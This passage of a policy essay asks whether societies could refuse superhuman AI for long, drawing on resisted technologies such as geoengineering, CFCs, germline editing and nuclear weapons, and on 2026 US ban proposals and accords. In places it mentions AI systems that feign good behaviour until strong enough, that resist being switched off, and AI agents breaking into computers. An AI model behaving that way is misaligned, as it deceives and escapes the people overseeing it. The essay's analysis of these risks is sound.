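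Astral Codex Ten argues that stopping technical progress altogether could require a general economic slowdown or measures that seem authoritarian. It favors finishing the safety work before AI becomes so cheap that an agreement is impossible to verify. Scher and colleagues respond to the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that superintelligence itself could give a few people unrivalled power, and that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict nuclear research.

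Plan A also calls for companies to be open about their research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this because people could learn which practices are frightening and stop them. But publishing methods also helps anyone with hidden chips. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's ideas spread gives the leader 2.9 more months before the follower catches up, so faster spread would leave the leader less time to respond. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing safety test results and keeping improvements in training efficiency secret, but inspectors would then have to check those improvements too.

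## Technologies that were wanted and not built

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) claim in *The future of AI is already written* that physical limits and economic incentives have already roughly settled which technologies people will develop and in what order, whatever governments decide. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which reaches the bottom despite any barriers people put in its way. If they are right, inspectors and limits on chips would achieve little.

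### The argument that nobody can choose

Inventors often arrive at the same idea at the same time. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in February 1876. Societies without contact have also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed separately from his for over 10,000 years, yet it had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which somebody finds soon after it becomes feasible.

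They then consider technologies that people seem to have refused. The United States nearly gave up nuclear power, but it could do so easily because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity. They argue that a fairer test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. They accept human cloning as a real exception but think it proves little, because cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

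They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", though delay may be possible. They expect AI to offer such advantages, and machines that replace workers to outcompete machines that assist them. For example, a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, while robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

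Luke Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to serve individual users. In *Technocalvinism*, he compares the view that technology's course is predetermined to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. He gives examples of societies that did not adopt the efficient solution. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but not on carts, and the Incas used llamas to carry goods but not to pull wagons. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia. Governments can also change which technologies are adopted. They subsidised solar and wind power for years before falling costs made both competitive with fossil fuels.

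Drago's more damaging charge is that the theory can't be falsified. If a technology spreads, Barnett and colleagues can say its advantage was decisive, and if it doesn't, they can say the advantage was too small or not enough time has passed. He adds that people who believed full automation was inevitable would not need to recruit engineers for it, as Mechanize does at the end of its essay. Both sides have a financial interest in the dispute, since Drago's company would profit if AI that assists people prevailed.

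Simultaneous discovery is weaker evidence of technological inevitability than it looks, because it shows only that no single inventor was indispensable. If Hall had lost interest in aluminium, the world would still have had Héroult's process, but a law binding both men might have prevented it. Drago's examples, however, don't refute the narrower claim that no society knowingly forgoes a decisive advantage while its competitors could take it. The Aztecs had no rival with carts until the Spanish came, and nobody gave up Roman concrete on principle.

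One can also accept technological determinism without being enthusiastic about where it leads. In the reply *Water Above the Ocean*, keller, a self-described technological determinist, objects that Barnett and colleagues give no evidence for their further claim that a highly automated world will be good.

The dispute can be tested only by estimating how much a technology was worth, and to whom, separately from whether anybody built it.

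### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* studies cases where an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not fall directly on that actor. This definition excludes people who hold back to protect themselves. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking others and searching the literature, then picked promising ones to study. By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated cases and a longer list of plausible ones.

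One of the three is geoengineering by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, but no country does it. Scientists published little on the subject until 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. The number of papers then rose from one or two a year to more than 50 by 2009. Most climate scientists remained opposed, which made funding scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against outdoor experiments. Researchers had tried to run two experiments with stratospheric particles since 2010, and neither had gone ahead. Because opponents prevented these tests, the method remained untested, and governments were therefore unwilling to use it.

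The restraint has weakened a little since. In April 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Baja California, as Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* recounts. The balloons were too few to cool the planet measurably, and the company gained little but publicity. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) still found only modelling and a handful of small outdoor experiments.

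A single country also has less reason to try geoengineering than the trillions of dollars in global benefits suggest. AI Impacts estimates that a large country acting alone would gain on the order of $10 billion a year, at most 1 per cent of the benefit to the world. It would also risk a dispute with any neighbour whose rainfall changed. And because unknown side effects could harm its own people, some of the restraint that looks like concern for others may be self-protection.

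Some countries have resisted the temptation of nuclear power and others have not. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023), France gets 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and closed its last plant by 1990. Germany decided to close its reactors in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, although the Japanese government has confirmed only one death from radiation there. In the United States, which never voted to stop, the regulator kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s.

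AI Impacts calculates what the United States lost as a result by supposing that nuclear plants, instead of coal, supplied a fifth of the country's electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year. With friendlier rules, nuclear power might cost $20 less per megawatt-hour, which would save $16 billion a year. Cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. These figures are close to an upper limit, because coal supplied only about a fifth of American electricity by 2022. If reactors replaced gas instead, they would save almost no money and prevent about 2,000 deaths. In Germany, closing half of the reactors added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. It saved $0.2 billion on waste and accident risk.

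Refusals to build a wanted technology can be reversed. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a reform of the American nuclear regulator. In an analysis for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf criticise the use of a supposed AI arms race to justify loosening nuclear regulation, and warn that it could lead officials to tolerate more radiation exposure. Demand for AI may therefore be weakening the older restraint on nuclear power.

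In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them. The trial takes about two months, whereas an ordinary trial has to wait until enough people catch the disease by chance. Since 1974, such research in the United States has needed approval from ethics committees called institutional review boards, which attract blame if a volunteer dies but little credit if a vaccine arrives early. AI Impacts (2023) estimates that challenge trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months, saving the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 lives. A second method, which compares deaths before and after vaccination, puts the number of lives saved at only about 20,000.

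Even the lower figure depends on an optimistic assumption. AI Impacts supposes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, but also says that preparation takes at least eight months. Scientists identified the virus in January 2020, so preparation would have ended in September at the earliest, and a two-month trial would have produced results in November, the same month as the ordinary trials. The restraint may therefore have done almost no harm in that pandemic, unless researchers had been willing to skip the preparation and expose volunteers to people who were already ill. Review boards have also approved dozens of challenge trials for other diseases, so the restraint was only partial.

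In all three cases, it is unclear who could have collected these gains. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases demonstrate strong resistance to temptation. For example, cleaner air benefits everyone who breathes it but earns nothing for the company that builds a reactor.

AI Impacts lists chlorofluorocarbons, biological weapons and human genetic engineering among the plausible cases, but has not investigated them. They are a harder test because somebody broke the rules in each of them.

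### Cloned and edited babies

In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first clone of an adult mammal. Some infertile couples and a few doctors wanted to do the same with people. Dozens of countries banned human cloning, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration calling on all members to do so. A company with ties to a religious sect announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence. Thirty years after Dolly's birth, nobody has shown that a human clone exists.

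People gave up little by not cloning humans. Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 reconstructed eggs, and scientists did not clone a monkey by the same method until late 2017. A doctor who tried it on people in the 1990s would have caused many miscarriages and probably the birth of some badly deformed children. Barnett and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that human cloning has been feasible for a generation. People who cite it as proof that humanity can refuse a useful technology also go too far, because so far it has hardly been useful to anyone.

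Editing the genes of embryos, so that children pass the changes on to their own descendants, is closer to being useful. Parents who carry a serious inherited disease want healthy children, although many can already have them by screening embryos. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* describes such editing as a line that almost everyone thought people should not cross. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports a survey of 39 countries in which 25 banned it by law and four, including China, banned it only by guidelines.

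In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed that two girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child from the experiment was born in 2019. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. He did not get rich, and China gained no lead over other countries. China has since made it a crime to implant edited embryos. But the breach also prompted discussion of how embryo editing might be allowed. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that the organisers of an international summit in November 2018 said clinical trials were still too risky, but added that it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards them.

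The restraint on germline editing now faces commercial pressure. Seventy countries prohibit the practice, but researchers can now edit embryos much more precisely, by changing a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands (Hunt, 2026, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*). Undark (2026) names three start-ups that had considered using embryo editing in pregnancies. One of them closed in March, and its co-founder Cathy Tie went on to start Origin Genomics, which aims to prove that the benefits of embryo editing outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*).

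In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), three professional bodies responded to such efforts by repeating their call for a ten-year moratorium. According to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, international oversight remains fragmented and largely voluntary, and the World Health Organization had not published the promised review of its 2021 framework by the end of 2025.

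A refusal based on danger weakens as the technology gets safer. Most scientists could agree to refuse in 2018 because the method was crude. If Origin Genomics can show that its edits are safe, only people with other objections, such as a dislike of designer babies, will still have a reason to refuse.

### A weapon banned and secretly made

Several armies wanted biological weapons in the twentieth century, and some built large programmes. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. Germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, the United States already had nuclear weapons, and American work on a cheap weapon of mass destruction might have shown poorer countries how to make one. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but it did not provide for routine inspections.

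The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western intelligence services suspected the truth but learned the programme's real size only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

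The cheating went on for most of two decades and achieved little. As far as anybody knows, the Soviet Union never used these weapons in a war. They could not deter an enemy, because the government denied having them. When the United States became suspicious, it did not restart its own programme, because its nuclear weapons already deterred a Soviet attack.

The case is therefore mixed evidence about agreements. A treaty without inspection completely failed to stop a determined superpower, and the other parties survived because the banned weapon added little to what both sides already had. An equally large secret programme to build superhuman AI could end very differently if the first to succeed gained a decisive advantage.

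### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Chemical companies wanted to sell them, and almost everyone bought products that contained them. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which reduced CFC production and eventually ended almost all of it. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

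The protocol gave reluctant governments reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and richer members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch. Chemical companies had also developed substitutes and could sell them instead, so the largest American producer came to support international limits.

Some producers cheated anyway. Emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, rose after 2012 by about 13,000 tonnes a year. Atmospheric scientists reported the rise in 2018 and later traced roughly half of it to eastern China, where CFC-11 was a cheap way to make foam. China cracked down, and emissions had fallen again by 2019. The cheating saved some money on insulation and delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. Discovery took about six years, which was soon enough for the ozone layer, but the response windows in Gan's model of an AI agreement last months.

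People gave up CFCs after making them for half a century. They might not be able to give up superhuman AI once somebody had built a system that resisted being switched off.

### The cases that such lists leave out

Researchers who look for temptations that societies resisted will find successes and overlook failures. Suppose societies had faced 100 strong temptations and resisted only ten. Researchers who studied three cases of resistance would find three successes, just as they would if societies had resisted 90. Such studies can prove that restraint is possible but not how often it works. Barnett and colleagues have the opposite bias and tend to overlook restraint, because a technology that people dropped early leaves little trace in history books.

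Their own list of failures includes attempts by Catholic monarchies to control the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. But in all three cases, governments tried to keep a technology from others who wanted it, often while using it themselves. These cases show how hard it is to maintain a monopoly, but they are weaker evidence about an agreement under which the strongest actors also abstain.

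Nuclear weapons are the most important case in which restraint failed. The United States began to build them largely because it feared that Germany would do so first. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was not close to having a bomb, but the United States still wanted one and the work continued. Only one scientist is known to have left the project on grounds of conscience after this finding.

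The United States tested a nuclear bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was meant to limit nuclear weapons to those five countries. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it and built weapons, although Israel has never confirmed this. North Korea joined in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Its weapons have probably made other countries less willing to attack it, so the government benefited from breaking its commitment, although doing so also led to sanctions and isolation.

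Yet Barnett and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion from this record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but more than 60 years later there are nine. Germany and Japan could build nuclear weapons but have not. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan started weapons programs and abandoned them, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. Some of these countries relied on American protection instead, and others gave in to American pressure. Most states have abstained from a weapon that offers a large military advantage, even when their rivals have it.

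AI Impacts points out in its review of the three cases that that is a considerable success for nuclear policy but might be a complete failure for AI. The danger from nuclear waste grows with the number of power stations, so stopping half of them removes about half of the danger. But if a single AI system can endanger the whole world, a regime that stops all but nine countries, or even all but one, does not prevent that danger.

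The eight cases can be set side by side as they stood in 2026:

| Technology | Who wanted it | What stopped or limited it | How long | Who broke ranks, and what it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Some scientists, potentially large countries | Scientific opposition, lack of funds, protests | Since the 1970s | A start-up with balloons; publicity |
| Nuclear power | Utilities, some governments | Votes, costly rules, accidents | Italy since 1990, Germany since 2023 | No need to cheat, since other countries build openly |
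| Challenge trials | Drug companies, volunteers | Ethics committees | Slower since 1974 | No known cheat in the COVID-19 case |
| Human cloning | A few couples and doctors | Laws, revulsion, technical failure | About 30 years | One unproven claim; publicity |
| Germline editing | Parents with inherited disease, start-ups | Laws, professional norms, safety fears | Over a decade, with a breach in 2018 | He Jiankui; three edited children and a prison sentence |
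| Biological weapons | Armed forces | Low military value, nuclear weapons, a treaty | Since 1975, with a huge violation | The Soviet Union; a secret arsenal it never used in war |
| CFCs | Manufacturers and consumers | Visible damage, substitutes, trade rules | Since 1987 | Foam makers; lower costs for a few years |
| Nuclear weapons | States with powerful enemies | A treaty, inspections, alliances, pressure | Since 1970, in most countries | North Korea; probable protection from attack |

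### How AI compares

Restraint has lasted best where the people who could break it had little to gain. A large country might earn $10 billion a year from geoengineering, and a factory that used CFC-11 saved a little on each block of foam. AI developers keep much more of the value they create, as AI Impacts expected in 2023, and their revenue has grown quickly since. A ban on superhuman systems would leave much of this revenue in place, but it would remove the gains that some developers and investors expect from those systems.

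Substitutes made it easier to give up both CFCs and nuclear power. For most customers, today's AI and specialised systems are a fairly good substitute for superhuman AI, much as chlorine-free coolants were for CFCs. Drago would add to these substitutes by developing very capable narrow systems and AI that works for individual people. But a better protein-folding program would not protect a government that fears a rival's superhuman AI. For such governments, the closest equivalent to America's nuclear guarantee would be a promise by the leading country to share its AI or not to use it against them, and they would have to trust that promise for as long as the lead lasted.

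Visible harm made several of these controversial technologies unacceptable. Scientists could map the ozone hole, and Chernobyl led Italians to vote against nuclear power. There were AI incidents in 2026, and pauses followed the break-in at Hugging Face, but people did not see the harm spread across a continent as they had after Chernobyl. Gradual disempowerment may never produce a comparable event, because each step can look like an ordinary business decision. Relying on accidents to prompt action is also risky. Germany changed its energy policy after Fukushima, which caused one confirmed radiation death, but not in response to the far larger number of deaths from coal smoke. Public alarm after an AI accident could likewise fall on the wrong systems.

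A few actors are easier to restrain than many. Making weapons-grade uranium takes large, conspicuous plants, and a small community of climate scientists was able to keep geoengineering off the agenda for decades. AI resembles uranium more than encryption as long as the most advanced systems need huge data centres full of chips that few companies can make. However, better algorithms reduce the number of chips required, whereas no comparable trend has removed the need for large plants to enrich uranium. Inspectors can also recognise a reactor early in its construction, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks like one updating a search engine. It is also too late for scientists to make AI taboo, because many thousands of them have built careers on it.

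In the cases where restraint has largely held, cheating did not give anyone a decisive advantage. The Soviet Union kept a secret biological arsenal for years without defeating anyone. If Aschenbrenner is right that a short lead in superintelligence could decide a war, a cheater on AI would have far more to gain than the Soviet Union did, and there is no good historical precedent for lasting restraint under those conditions. But if whoever builds superhuman AI is likely to lose control of it, a cheater gains nothing by succeeding, and cheating is less tempting than it was with nuclear weapons. History offers little help in deciding which of these is closer to the truth, because no bomb has ever acted against its owner on its own.

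Barnett and colleagues are right that restraint is hardest when a technology offers a quick, large and exclusive advantage, and AI could offer all three. They claim that prevention must fail in such cases, but their main evidence is nuclear weapons, which most countries did not build. The countries that did build them had powerful enemies. A government's belief about how useful a technology is also matters as much as its actual usefulness. Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for a verified agreement because his advisers had concluded that the weapons were not worth having.

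## How long a society could go on refusing

Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and none of his successors restarted it, though any of them might have decided that Nixon's advisers were wrong. A treaty, and later a criminal law, made restarting it harder. Refusing superhuman AI for decades would need similar legal support, because the people who dislike it today will not be the ones deciding in 50 years.

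### How dislike becomes a limit

To stop a technology they dislike, people have to organise, persuade voters or legislators to pass a law, and make sure that officials enforce it. After some years the law may become as hard to repeal as it was to pass, because it has gained defenders such as firms that have adapted their business to it, inspectors who earn their living from it, and young people who have grown up thinking of it as normal.

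American opposition to data centres has gone furthest along this path. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

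Many of these limits are modest. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists five Ohio towns that banned data centres outright and four that banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Some measures elsewhere last just 180 days. A Kansas measure, by contrast, places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026).

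The limits may already be giving some companies a reason to want them kept. National Law Review points out that owners of existing data centres now face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. A company that opposed the limits in November could therefore defend them a few years later.

But none of these votes prohibits any kind of AI. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that voters mostly objected to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Some analysts quoted in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* think projects might move to other states.

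The campaign against superhuman AI itself is at an earlier stage. The nonbinding Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Eleven months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress.

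The House version, as described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, would permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could disempower humanity, with up to 20 years in prison for some reckless violations. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, estimates that training GPT-4 took about that much computation, so the pause would cover models on the scale of those released in 2023. The bill also calls for international agreements to prevent superintelligence in other countries, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

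Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence was still in committee in late 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Landes, in TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that Sanders intends to revive the bill in January. President Trump could still veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override him. In September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that he has also argued for milder rules because China might catch up.

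If the ban became law, the same obstacles that now block it would make it hard to repeal. A later president who wanted superhuman AI would need Congress to repeal the ban, and a determined minority could probably prevent that. Undermining enforcement would be easier. The head of the new department would adjust the computing threshold every year, so a hostile administration might be able to loosen the pause without repealing anything, or it might decline to prosecute.

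Trump's administration prefers to let companies police themselves. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document summarised in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models, assign an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. The accord is voluntary, and it appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Its text does allow for the measures to become law later, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

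The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A company could meet all of these commitments and still build superhuman AI. It could also do so while complying with the main state laws on advanced AI. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

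| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on building | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | A petition | None, though it asks for a prohibition | Nobody needs to |
| California and New York laws | One in force, one about to be | Regulate safety plans and reporting | State legislatures, or Congress |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines set | Regulates through audits | Any company, for itself |
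| Local data-centre measures | Approved by voters | Restrict sites, not models | Mostly local voters or officials |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee | Would prohibit superhuman AI and pause large training runs | Congress and the president |

### Waiting for accidents or for layoffs

Higher electricity bills were enough to get data centres restricted, but a ban on superhuman AI would need a stronger motive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), think accidents might provide one. They use the term "cultural plateau" for societies banning dangerous AI research and enforcing the ban.

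In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred explain why it might be better to let some AI accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban. People are unlikely to support a ban unless they can see AI doing harm. Ordinary safety work may therefore make a ban less likely, because it prevents the small accidents that would let people see that harm.

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that anyone may knowingly make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come or prove unnecessary. An accident would also have to be neither too small nor too large. Companies can present a small one as a fixable technical fault, and a very large one may come too late. The most dangerous systems might cause no accidents beforehand, because a deceptive system could behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

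Events in 2026 support the objection about small accidents. After AI agents had broken into several organisations' computers, the White House accord included a request that companies make sure their models don't hack into systems. This approach treats the break-ins as a fault to repair. Alarm about the break-ins probably helped Sanders and Casar find supporters, but not enough to pass the bill that year.

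Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on job losses, which companies would find harder to dismiss as a glitch. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, unions could lead a movement much larger than today's AI safety groups. Small business owners might join if rapid automation threatened them too. The coalition could demand an international ban that froze AI at a level where it could not threaten more jobs. As a side effect, the ban would prevent superhuman AI. It would also cover the 8-dollar machine, which a ban on superhuman systems would leave on sale.

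Sterri and Skjelbred's proposal requires fast automation. If firms replace people gradually, some workers find other jobs, governments placate the rest with small concessions, and many blame themselves for not learning new skills. The two therefore suggest that supporters of a ban might, in the short run, favour faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

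They concede that this is ethically dubious, but consider it better than exploiting accidents, because society generally lets firms replace workers with machines. Mass unemployment could also bring authoritarian governments to power, increase tension between countries and give a larger number of skilled people a motive to misuse AI, all of which would make an international ban harder to reach. Some campaigners would also have to speed up automation while others organised its victims, and workers would hardly trust the second group enough to follow it once they found out about the first.

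The ban might also come too late, because a company can build a dangerous model and use it in its own research long before AI has replaced many workers. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors want to see profitable products before they pay for the next model. That reply is weaker for a company with a lot of cash. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic raised 81 billion dollars when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. The company could do a lot of research with that money before needing another product.

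So far displacement looks gradual. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Young people who were not hired are harder to organise than workers laid off from the same factory.

Workers lose bargaining power as machines replace them, so they are best placed to win a ban before most of the layoffs, but their anger may peak afterwards. Sterri and Skjelbred partly allow for this, because they think the mere expectation of layoffs could mobilise people.

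### What wears a refusal down

If a ban works, no catastrophe happens, and people gradually forget why they wanted it. After 50 years, someone who was 20 when the ban began would be 70, and most voters would know about the original alarm only from older people or from school.

Meanwhile, the benefits people had given up would become more visible, while the disaster that the ban had prevented would remain unseen. A patient with an incurable disease, for example, could point to research that superhuman AI might complete.

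War would raise the value of having superhuman AI. In the simplest model of two states, a catastrophe was nine times as bad as winning was good, and a state held back alongside its rival once the chance of losing control passed 10 per cent. If a war tripled the value of winning, that threshold would rise to 3/(3 + 9), or 25 per cent. A government that put the chance of losing control at 20 per cent throughout would therefore abstain in peacetime and build during the war.

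Governments also change. The United States would hold 12 or 13 presidential elections in 50 years, and any of the winners might think the danger is imaginary. Every other country able to build superhuman AI would have its own elections, successions or coups.

Together, these pressures give a yearly probability *h* that the refusal collapses. Its chance of surviving *n* years is then (1 − *h*)^*n*. The chance of surviving 50 years is about 36 per cent (0.98⁵⁰) if *h* is 2 per cent, and about 90 per cent (0.998⁵⁰) if *h* is 0.2 per cent. A society would find it hard to tell from experience which value of *h* was right, because even at 2 per cent the refusal would probably survive its first 30 years.

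Refusal is also less likely to last if it depends on more countries. If nine countries all had to keep refusing, and each independently had a 0.2 per cent chance of giving up in any year, the chance that all nine were still refusing after 50 years would be 41 per cent.

The yearly risk is unlikely to stay constant. Habits and vested interests could lower it over time. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would raise it, because they leave less time to respond when someone cheats. The table compares hypothetical cases.

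| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of surviving 50 years | Chance of lasting indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 2% throughout | 36% | 0 |
| 0.2% throughout | 90% | 0 |
| Starts at 0.2% and doubles every ten years | 53% | 0 |
| Starts at 2% and halves every ten years | 68% | 67% |

If the risk of a refusal ending in any given year stays constant, however small, the refusal will eventually end. For it to last indefinitely, the risk has to keep falling towards zero, which seems unlikely if cheating keeps getting cheaper. A refusal that starts out fragile but becomes a habit can outlast one that starts out ten times as reliable but slowly weakens. An agreement that limited chips and research would do more to keep the risk from rising than one that relied on fear.

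The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats a collapse of the ban as final. If a country abandoned the ban but needed five years to build superhuman AI, a new government could reinstate the ban in that time, or other countries could press it to do so. If the ban can be restored after a collapse, refusal may last much longer than the yearly figure suggests.

### If a few accept what the rest refuse

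Those who refuse also risk losing ground to those who don't. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes an evolutionary argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires only that things vary, pass on their traits, and have some traits that spread better than others. Companies and armies vary in how much they delegate to AI, and rivals copy whatever succeeds. If those that delegate more do better, delegation spreads even if nobody wanted that result. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside similarly warn in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that competition could drive people to deploy AI unsafely, even though this is in no one's best interest.

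A small group of countries that adopt advanced AI can overtake a majority that keeps refusing it. If countries with 5 per cent of the world's output adopt it and grow by 10 per cent a year, while the rest abstain and grow by 2 per cent, the adopters will have half of the world's output after 39 years. If the adopters' economies doubled every year, as in the scenario for Plan A, this would take less than five years. They could then buy more weapons and allies than the others.

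The abstainers therefore have to stop the adopters, which is easiest at the start, when the abstainers still have 95 per cent of the output. They could refuse to trade with the adopters or sell them chips, much as members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs. A successfully enforced worldwide ban would leave no adopters for selection to favour. Selection also favours adopters only if they keep control of their AI, but if they lose control, the AI could threaten everyone, including the abstainers.

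Groups that refuse a technology can sometimes survive next to more powerful neighbours. The Amish in North America reject many modern technologies, and their numbers keep growing, but they depend on a government that tolerates and protects them. People who refused AI might live comfortably on similar terms, but they would still be disempowered if the adopters decided everything important.

The worry about falling behind applies to a single country too. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) argues against treating AGI as inevitable. In a comment, Carl Shulman replies that if the United States slowed down alone, the international race would tighten and leave less room for safety later. Another commenter, Larks, suggests that China might then slow down as well, either because it had less reason to hurry or because it relies on copying the leader. Shulman thinks the point about copying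 has some merit, but expects the gap between the two countries to narrow anyway. He supports an agreement between governments and opposes an American pause without one.

Stopping every adopter might require very intrusive government. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The default here is a world in which states can't reliably stop small groups from doing something dangerous, can't solve their most serious coordination problems, and have at least a few citizens who would cause destruction if they could. Protecting such a world could take far more effective policing within countries and much stronger governance between them. In Bostrom's most extreme example, everyone wears a device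 that continuously sends video and sound to monitoring stations. He recognises that such surveillance could also support tyranny.

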